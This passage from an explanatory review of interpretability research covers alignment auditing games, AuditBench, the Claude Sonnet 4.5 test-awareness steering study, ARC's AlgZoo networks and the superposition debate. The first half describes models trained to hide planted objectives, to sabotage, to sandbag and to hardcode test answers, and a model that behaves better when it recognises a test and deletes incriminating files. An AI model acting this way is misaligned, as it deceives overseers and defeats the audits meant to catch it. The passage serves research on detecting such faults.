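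Neither trick worked on the replica after the concealment training, but Sheshadri and colleagues found a promising entry in a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. The entry was active both where the model exploited a bias and on the documents about biases. However, on ordinary chats in the unmodified model it responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game on the replica and were unsure whether the entry would have led an auditor to the objective.

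### AI agents as auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large study. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that avoids these limits because it can repeat an investigation any number of times with no memory of earlier runs. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it began to suspect from the interpretability tools that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

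A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs and tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so either the agents often made the same mistakes or the system failed to recognise correct answers.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game, because the researchers could repeat the investigation many times. But they had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's success rate may not carry over to other models.

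### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A test with a single hidden objective might happen to suit one method. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on chats that showed it or on documents that described it. They also taught concealment in two ways, either by training a model only to imitate evasive answers or by penalising confessions as well. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

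Sheshadri and colleagues' concealment training penalized models for confessing. It cut the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those trained on chats.

An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because the agent might include a common fault such as flattery among its ten guesses without much evidence. But the rule was the same for every set of tools, so comparing them is still fair.

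With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools also worked without access to the audited model's internals. The agent won most often, 58.0% of the time, with a tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the audited model write the user's next message, and the other had it finish an answer that began with words chosen for it. When the agent used the same three techniques without the helper, it won about 35% of the time, no more often than with chat alone.

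The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of steering. On average, they helped with only one of the four types of model:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they taught concealment | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Chats | Imitation | Almost none (about 34% with and without them) |
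| Documents | Penalties for confessing | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Chats | Penalties for confessing | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults and the agent wasted time investigating them.

One exception was a model trained on documents that was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because dictionary entries about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Defenders of autoencoders had promised this kind of discovery. However, two of the external tools succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs, and another internal tool, which uses a language model to describe activations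 in words, succeeded in 14.

Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The autoencoder turned up an entry about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same evidence.

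A better tool can also change the ranking. *AuditBench* tested one way of steering towards honesty, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) introduces another. On the models trained on documents, the new method raised the success rate from about 43% without steering to between 83% and 91%, so it is risky to reject a whole class of methods because one version failed. But the best external tool had already reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of document-trained models, so this result doesn't show that internal methods have overtaken external ones.

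Results also vary with the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for medical use and had an agent look for them. All three internal tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering lowered its score for age bias by 0.21. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) leaves comparison of its method with other auditing methods to later work. The method is meant to expose hidden behaviours by briefly training the model on a small, fixed set of examples, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them.

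### Audits that include harmless models

Every model in *AuditBench* has a fault, so the benchmark doesn't test for false alarms. Some other auditing games include harmless models to test for them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and gave all five to a human auditor, who had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated testing agent.

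The auditor classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also collected incriminating transcripts for the other two, but averaging over thousands of other transcripts obscured them. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This audit relied on what the models did and said, not on their activations.

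*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the auditors lost. They had to distinguish models that were hiding their abilities from harmless models with distracting habits.

### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped misbehaving

Sometimes the question comes from events, as it did before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic put the model in 100 invented situations that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the new model never misbehaved, but that more than 80% of the time it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. This result therefore did not show how the model would behave when it took a situation to be real. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside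 group that tested the model, had a similar worry about its low rates of deception.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to stop the model from recognising tests. The simplest method used a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one list from the other:

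v = a(fictional) − a(real)

Then, while the model dealt with a test situation, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from its activations at every token:

x′ = x − cv

Here c sets the strength. Too small a value had no effect, and too large a value made the model write nonsense. The researchers tried four directions from pairs of prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

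Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations. For most directions, the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random dictionary entries at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so the misbehavior was not just a result of disturbing the model.

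The 8% figure is less precise than it seems, because it is the highest of 14 results on the same 100 situations. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest would still reach 8% about half the time by chance. The true figure could also be higher, since the model may still have detected some of the tests without this appearing in its output.

The effect also varied from test to test. In 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. Suppression made no difference in a test on financial crime.

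Anthropic considered two other explanations. Steering might have weakened the model's reasoning, since in one example the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The directions might also have mixed "this is a test" with something like "behave ethically", so that suppressing one suppressed the other. Anthropic thought this second explanation unlikely, partly because the prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. It concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and that the model had also improved in ways that didn't depend on recognising them.

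This result was useful, and nobody had picked the problem for being solvable. Reverse engineering contributed little to it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless here, and that subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts had worked.

The system card reports somewhat more success with autoencoders. They helped the researchers notice that concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" became more active on these tests during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, two interventions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One suppressed the autoencoder entry for that concept, and the other came from a pair of prompts. Researchers had spent years on autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one, but autoencoders did not beat simple steering.

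In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Unlike an auditing game, this case has no known answer, so researchers can't check how accurate their 8% estimate was.

### Planted goals and natural ones

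In an auditing game, the answer is known because someone planted the fault, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes only a small part of what a model represents, and that people can interpret those changes. They cite a study in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after such training and identified the subject of the training more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a clear difference.

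But natural faults are not necessarily harder to find. Few real models have been trained specifically to resist auditors, and in *AuditBench* such training made a large difference. Success averaged 51% across tools on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a future model with a dangerous goal will resemble, so good results on one type should offer little reassurance.

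Many of the successes may also come from reading the training data. Semantic search searches that data directly. The best external tool in *AuditBench* may read it indirectly, because a model that learned its behaviour from documents can reveal that behaviour when it continues plain text. This tool's largest gains were on the models trained on documents. On the hardest type of model, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

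Reading the training data is a good way for a developer who has it to find a fault. This works best when a document describes the goal, as the planted documents did. If a model learned to mislead people because misleading answers received higher scores, there might be no such document.

An audit is also a poor test of the theory behind a tool, because a tool can be useful even if the theory is wrong. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries with a theory that put the earth at the centre. Similarly, an auditor can get a good idea from an autoencoder even if its entries are not the units the model uses. Steering Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't show that the model represents "being tested" as a single direction. Fourteen different directions reduced its remarks about tests, and Anthropic suspected that the real representation was complicated.

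A failed audit is just as hard to interpret. The cause could be the theory, the tool or the auditor, as with the agents that ignored the clue about programming problems. Lakatos described the same difficulty with failed predictions, and a defender of autoencoders can always blame the agent. *AuditBench* at least makes that excuse testable, because anyone can rerun the same tools with a better agent.

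Hidden-goal audits may also test the wrong ability. They mostly test whether a method can uncover something unexpected, but Marks put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in that ability. Marks saw most of the value in cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might be based on its estimate of what is true or on its estimate of what the user believes. If both estimates are accurate, the answer is the same either way when the user is right, so examples that people can check may not show which estimate the model is using. An auditor who already suspected that the model was following the user's beliefs would still have to find and remove the mechanism responsible, which is a different task from guessing a planted secret.

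## Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

An auditor can find a planted fault while understanding very little of the rest of the model. Full reverse engineering is more demanding, and researchers who still aim for it might be expected to manage it on very small networks first. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, offers a collection of such networks as a test in *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026.

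The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers set during training. The largest network that ARC's researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters. They also spent substantial effort on the next largest they studied closely, which had 432, but failed to understand it fully.

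Hilton thought researchers with ambitious goals had put too much work into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so Hilton considered success on these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

### A network with ten parameters

The simplest case that Hilton explains is a network that receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one, so the network has to say which is smaller. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and updates the same neurons after each. It has two neurons, A and B. After some rescaling that doesn't affect the output, they work like this:

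1. After the first number, A₁ = ReLU(x₀) and B₁ = ReLU(−x₀), where ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
2. After the second number, A = ReLU(x₁ − pA₁ + qB₁) and B = ReLU(−x₁ + rA₁ − sB₁). The weights p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.
3. The network computes Δ = βB − αA, where α and β are positive. It chooses the first number if Δ is negative and the second if Δ is positive.

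If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, A would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B would be ReLU(x₀ − x₁). On the input (3, 5), A is 2 and B is 0, so the network correctly chooses the first number. On (5, 3), A is 0 and B is 2, so it correctly chooses the second. Hilton built a network like this by hand, and it always gives the correct answer.

The trained weights are less tidy, but the network is still right whenever only one neuron is active. Suppose x₀ is positive and only A is active. Since B = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁) is zero, x₁ must be at least rx₀. Since r is at least 1, x₁ is also at least x₀, so the first number is the right choice. The other cases work the same way.

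Both neurons are active only when the two numbers are fairly close. For positive x₀, the network then computes

Δ = (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁

This always has the right sign only if αp + βr equals α + β. In the trained network, the two sums agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), and a similar balance holds for negative x₀. The network therefore makes mistakes only on pairs of numbers that differ by less than about that proportion. If both numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, this happens about once in 13,000 pairs (2π × 2,048). The researchers measured an error rate very close to that when they ran the network.

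### Error at equal computation

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, because it uses the network's structure, rather than runs on samples, to work out how well the network performs. ARC holds that explaining why a network performs well means producing such an estimate. A mechanistic estimate can still be very poor. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might deduce from this that it is right 10% of the time, which explains almost nothing.

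ARC therefore compares estimates with random sampling, the ordinary way to measure accuracy. If a network is right with probability P, the typical error (the standard error) from N random samples is

√(P(1 − P) / N)

For a network that is right 95% of the time, estimating accuracy from 1,000 samples gives a typical error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The 432-parameter network needs roughly 3,000 multiplications to process one list, so 1,000 samples take about three million. A mechanistic estimate that used three million multiplications would need a typical error of about 0.7 points or less to match sampling.

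Someone who guessed 95% for this network would do well without calculating anything. To rule out luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a network. Researchers can make these versions with little compute by adding noise to the weights, or with more compute by retraining from different random starting points.

Sampling is a better baseline than many in the field, such as the zeros used to calculate loss recovered, because an engineer would really use it and can make it more accurate by drawing more samples. On the ten-parameter network, the mechanistic estimate took a handful of operations to reach an accuracy that would have required tens of thousands of samples.

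### Surprise accounting

ARC's stricter test measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained, and also charges for the explanation itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduced it with this formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability P is log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

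The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Three explanations have very different totals:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so each output is like a coin toss | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits | about 107 bits |
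| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, and an OR joins them | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The best explanation takes 23 bits because someone has to check 23 details of the gates, each of which could have been different. After that, nothing about the output is surprising, since either a statement or its opposite must be true.

ARC compares the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. For example, if training amounted to picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks, the amount would be 40 bits. An explanation whose total is no higher than the amount of optimization counts as full understanding, because there is no reason to expect a better one. A lookup table can qualify if the network has only memorized its answers and no explanation has a lower total.

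For the ten-parameter network, Hilton counted 14 bits for checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the cases where one neuron is active, and about 22 bits for the two near-perfect balances. The total of about 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimization that training applied, though Hilton did not measure that amount separately.

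The count is also partly subjective. The four comparisons seem to follow from the earlier checks on the weights, which would reduce the total to about 36. In the circuit, noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only options considered. A researcher who considered more kinds of gate would have to count more bits. These choices hardly matter when comparing totals of 23 and 107, but they could matter when deciding whether an explanation of a real network is complete.

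ARC also supported the work on compact proofs, but it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst case. ARC instead makes estimates by assuming that small effects are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 ignored connections, this method would give an expected total shift of about 0.3 rather than 10. The estimate has no guarantee, however. It will be wrong if the connections have a pattern that nobody has noticed, and a safety researcher may care most about patterns that are hard to notice.

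### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every case separately would have made the explanation too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several cases at once. Their estimates roughly matched the results from sampling. They thought they more or less fully understood the network, although they were less sure of this than for the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

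The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking it case by case is infeasible because each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many may never occur. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network takes up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used one bit for each of 14,000 cases would be longer than the network.

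The researchers looked for features instead, as most people in the field would have done, and found some clear ones. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Three others compare the latest number with a maximum, and for two of them that maximum leaves out one particular earlier number. These "leave-one-out" maximums help with the task. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, the maximum without the 9 is 7, the second-largest number.

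The researchers extended this idea to build a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. This does not explain the trained network, though it might have passed for an explanation in many papers. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the researchers could not match most of them to neurons in their own version. They had analysed five, and most of the other 11 had many more strong connections than those five. They also had not worked out how the small errors in their approximations add up. Estimating the trained network's error rate from the hand-built one would give 1%, but the actual rate is 4.7%.

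Hilton therefore counted the explanation as incomplete and challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on this network. ARC would consider such a method a major research breakthrough, even though the network fits on a single page. This makes older reports of complete explanations look less secure. Redwood Research had already used causal scrubbing to find that its account of a small bracket-matching network was subtly wrong.

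### What readers found

Some readers took up the challenge in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One studied four neurons and found that their activity could be predicted from a weighted combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest number had appeared. This accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The reader acknowledged having only a partial idea of how the network's weights produce this pattern, and not knowing how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

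Another reader, Martin Keane, got further by setting every number in the list to zero except the two largest, which raised the network's accuracy to 100% and made its behaviour easier to see. The network's activity then seems to move along a spiral as it reads the list, and the angle it has reached encodes a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so there was no small circuit to isolate.

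Another participant asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane noticed that after a large number appears, the neurons switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence. For a given sequence, the rest of the calculation is linear, so Keane could combine the remaining steps into a single table of numbers. Each pair of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own table, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs.

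Keane doubted that this was exactly what the challenge required, and the discussion did not produce an accuracy estimate. The simplification may be part of the difficulty. If the network never makes a mistake when the other eight numbers are zero, its mistakes on ordinary lists must depend on those numbers. An analysis that leaves them out can explain how the network succeeds, but not why its accuracy is 95.3% rather than 99%.

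### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that every network has a fairly short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

In symbols, M is a type of network and θ its parameters. The network's output M_θ(c, x) depends on a question c and a random input x. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π of about the same length as θ or shorter, such that for every error tolerance ε:

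1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than that of 1/ε² samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

E is an average and Var is a variance. For a single question with 1,000 samples and 95% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.0475 / 1,000, and its square root is the 0.7 percentage points calculated above.

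The question c closes a loophole in an earlier version, where π could contain the network's average output and G could copy it. Now π has to be fixed before a question is drawn at random, and there can be far too many questions for π to list all the answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of reasoning that the term excludes. Suppose the only available explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that G checks. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 but keep an average of 0 for the rest, because it has found no structural reason to link the two groups.

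The conjecture is hard to refute because it asserts that an explanation exists, and a researcher who fails to find one can always suppose that somebody else might. ARC also has a more useful version, in which a second program has to find the explanation while the network is being trained, in a comparable amount of time. Claims about particular methods are easier to test, since researchers can check whether a method beats sampling on a given set of networks.

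ARC is interested in this because sampling can miss rare disasters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. If they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling even on networks with little structure will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

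### A result on wide random networks

ARC has achieved its goal for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with n neurons in every layer and random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, given its weights.

Their method starts with a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input. For a single neuron that receives a number from a standard bell curve and applies ReLU, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 1,000 samples would typically give an error of about 0.018. In later layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers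 that describe the averages, the correlations and the departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants improves the estimate but takes more computation.

To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of about n if the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks agreed with it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

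The new method did especially well on rare events. Drawing N samples gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with similar computation, the method was sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in N.

These advantages over a strong baseline have limits. The method works less well on deep networks, and in practice it often takes longer than sampling because the researchers did not optimize the code for their hardware. More importantly, it relies on the weights being random, and training can create specific departures from a bell curve that the method does not track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as a much harder next step.

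It therefore doesn't help much with the 432-parameter network, which is narrow, recurrent and trained. ARC had not solved the problem even for random recurrent networks when it published the principle. These networks use the same weights at every step, so complicated structure can arise in them by chance.

### What the failure says about large models

Hilton's argument from small networks to large ones is plausible, but tiny networks may be unusually tangled. The hand-built network needed 22 neurons to do what the trained network does with 16, so the trained neurons probably have to share work. A language model has far more neurons and might do the same task with separate, tidier parts. But it also has far more to represent, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, its features overlap too.

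A small network may also contain no tidy algorithm. One of the two puzzles that Stephen Casper set in 2023 was a transformer with a secret rule. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* explains that Casper marked it as solved with an asterisk, because the solvers had not recovered the rule as a program but had made a strong case that doing so was infeasible.

The choice of network also matters. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) note that recurrent networks trained on the same task can perform equally well with strikingly different internal solutions, so ARC's researchers may have picked a hard one. They have released five more networks with the same design. Testing a method on these would show whether it works generally or only on the network that inspired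 it.

Researchers can also fail ARC's tests and still learn something useful. The readers learned a good deal about how the network finds its answer, which might be all an engineer needs. A method could also pass without anyone understanding the network, because ARC expects explanations of large models to be as incomprehensible to people as the models themselves. ARC still aims for a complete account of the network but no longer assumes that a person will be able to read it. Hilton called the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

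It is harder to tell whether the failure reflects a weak framework or too little effort. ARC had worked on this family of networks for far longer than on any other in the collection, but only a handful of people did that work. Two readers made visible progress in their spare time, which suggests that more effort would have found more features. The researchers also jumped from 32 parameters to 432, so nobody knows where between the two their methods stop working. A group could find out with fairly little effort by spending a fixed amount of time on each size in between.

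But more features may not be enough. ARC's researchers and both readers got stuck at the same point, with a good description of some neurons but no way to calculate the accuracy from it. The usual interpretability methods help people find and name features, but offer little help in working out the combined effect of all the approximations. This looks more like a gap in the framework than a lack of effort. Hilton expected that closing it would require combining features with the case-by-case analysis used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of this process.

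## The superposition hypothesis under challenge in 2026

When people cannot make sense of a network's neurons, they usually blame superposition, the idea that a network has more features than neurons and so represents unrelated features with the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce this idea, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for it. Cammarata wrote that most neurons make sense as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* while at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, the company that developed parameter decomposition.

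### How superposition became a shared assumption

*Zoom In* based the idea on two examples from InceptionV1. One was the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car-detecting neuron feeds into several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature as a pattern across the dog neurons, for later neurons to read. The circuit seemed to be the stronger evidence. A neuron might respond to both cats and cars for many reasons, but in the circuit the network already had a separate car feature and then mixed it with dogs, apparently to save space.

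In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out a theory of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When the features were rare, the networks stored more features than there were numbers to hold them.

An invented example shows why rarity matters. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network can keep only one number, h. It has two options:

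- **Store one feature.** If h = x₁, the network reproduces x₁ perfectly. For x₂ it can only output the average, p, so its average squared error is p(1 − p).
- **Store both.** If h = x₁ − x₂, the network outputs ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂. Both outputs are right unless both features are 1. In that case h is 0 and both outputs are wrong, so the average squared error is 2p².

If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0099 when storing one feature and 0.0002 when storing both, about 50 times smaller. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.25 and 0.5, so storing one is better. In this example, letting the features overlap reduces the error only when each is present less than a third of the time.

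The theory explains how superposition could help a network but doesn't show that large networks use it. The two features in the example have nothing in common, so similarity can't explain why the network groups them. Real features can be similar, as a cat looks more like a dog than like a car.

Low interpretability scores for neurons in 2023 seemed to confirm superposition, but poor tools could also have produced them, because a low score shows only that nobody found an explanation. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

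Belief in superposition made sparse autoencoders seem necessary rather than merely convenient. If a network combines features only because they don't interfere with each other, many other combinations would have worked almost as well. Knowing which features share a neuron then reveals almost nothing, and researchers have to untangle the features before they can study anything. Sparse autoencoders try to do that. Some researchers still started from this assumption in 2026. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study published in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) took it as given that neurons are polysemantic.

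### The misread examples

Cammarata now thinks the car-to-dog circuit was an ordinary one. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from them, but Cammarata reports that "nothing reads that combination". The team had published only one such circuit because it had seen only one, and Cammarata knows of no examples from anyone else.

In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) writes that the supposed dog neurons seem to detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. The original researchers had relied partly on a program that generates the image that most activates a neuron. InceptionV1's training photographs include far more dogs than cars, so the program tended to settle on images of dogs. When Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit, they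 found that the car feature picks up the information "facing forwards" in these neurons and then continues to the circuits that classify cars and dogs.

The cat-and-car neuron has a similar explanation. According to 高, it detects V shapes and also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. The team found this by generating images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it.

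The foxes and flames are better evidence than the original photographs, because nobody who believed in a "cat and car" neuron would have expected them. But pointed outlines are common, and people easily find a shared shape once they see the pictures. A cleaner test would use drawings of a V at different angles on a plain background, like the artificial curves in *Zoom In*.

### A tidier image network

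The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

The essay's best test of superposition varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. The hypothesis predicts that a small network will combine unrelated things, but the neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories instead. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

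In a more extreme version, the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten curve detectors that had each covered a different angle.

This second experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it sounds. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, and the toy example shows that a network may not benefit from overlapping features that common, so a believer in superposition could have predicted the same result. The later layers of the smaller networks represent rarer features, which makes them a fairer test, although Cammarata's team still decided which neurons counted as interpretable.

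The retrained network also differs from the one that puzzled people in 2020. It shows that messy neurons are avoidable, but provides less evidence about why the original ones were messy. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to spread into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

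### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and can go on to detect things related to those. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata had suggested the idea in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper on image and text models, before watching how neurons changed during training.

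Under both hypotheses, a neuron can respond to several things. In superposition, features share a neuron because they seldom appear together, whereas in recursive generalization they share it because each resembles something the neuron already detects. A researcher who knows part of what a neuron does can therefore guess much of the rest only if the parts are related.

A chain of resemblances can connect almost anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron whose chain runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. If every concept had 30 close neighbours (an invented number), a chain of three steps could reach up to 27,000 concepts. A researcher would then rarely fail to find a connection, which is the weakness Popper saw in Adler's theory.

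Watching neurons during training makes the claim easier to refute. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", this explanation would have been wrong. A chain written down only after training has not been tested this way.

### Ninety percent of poles

The essay's rough estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. About 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

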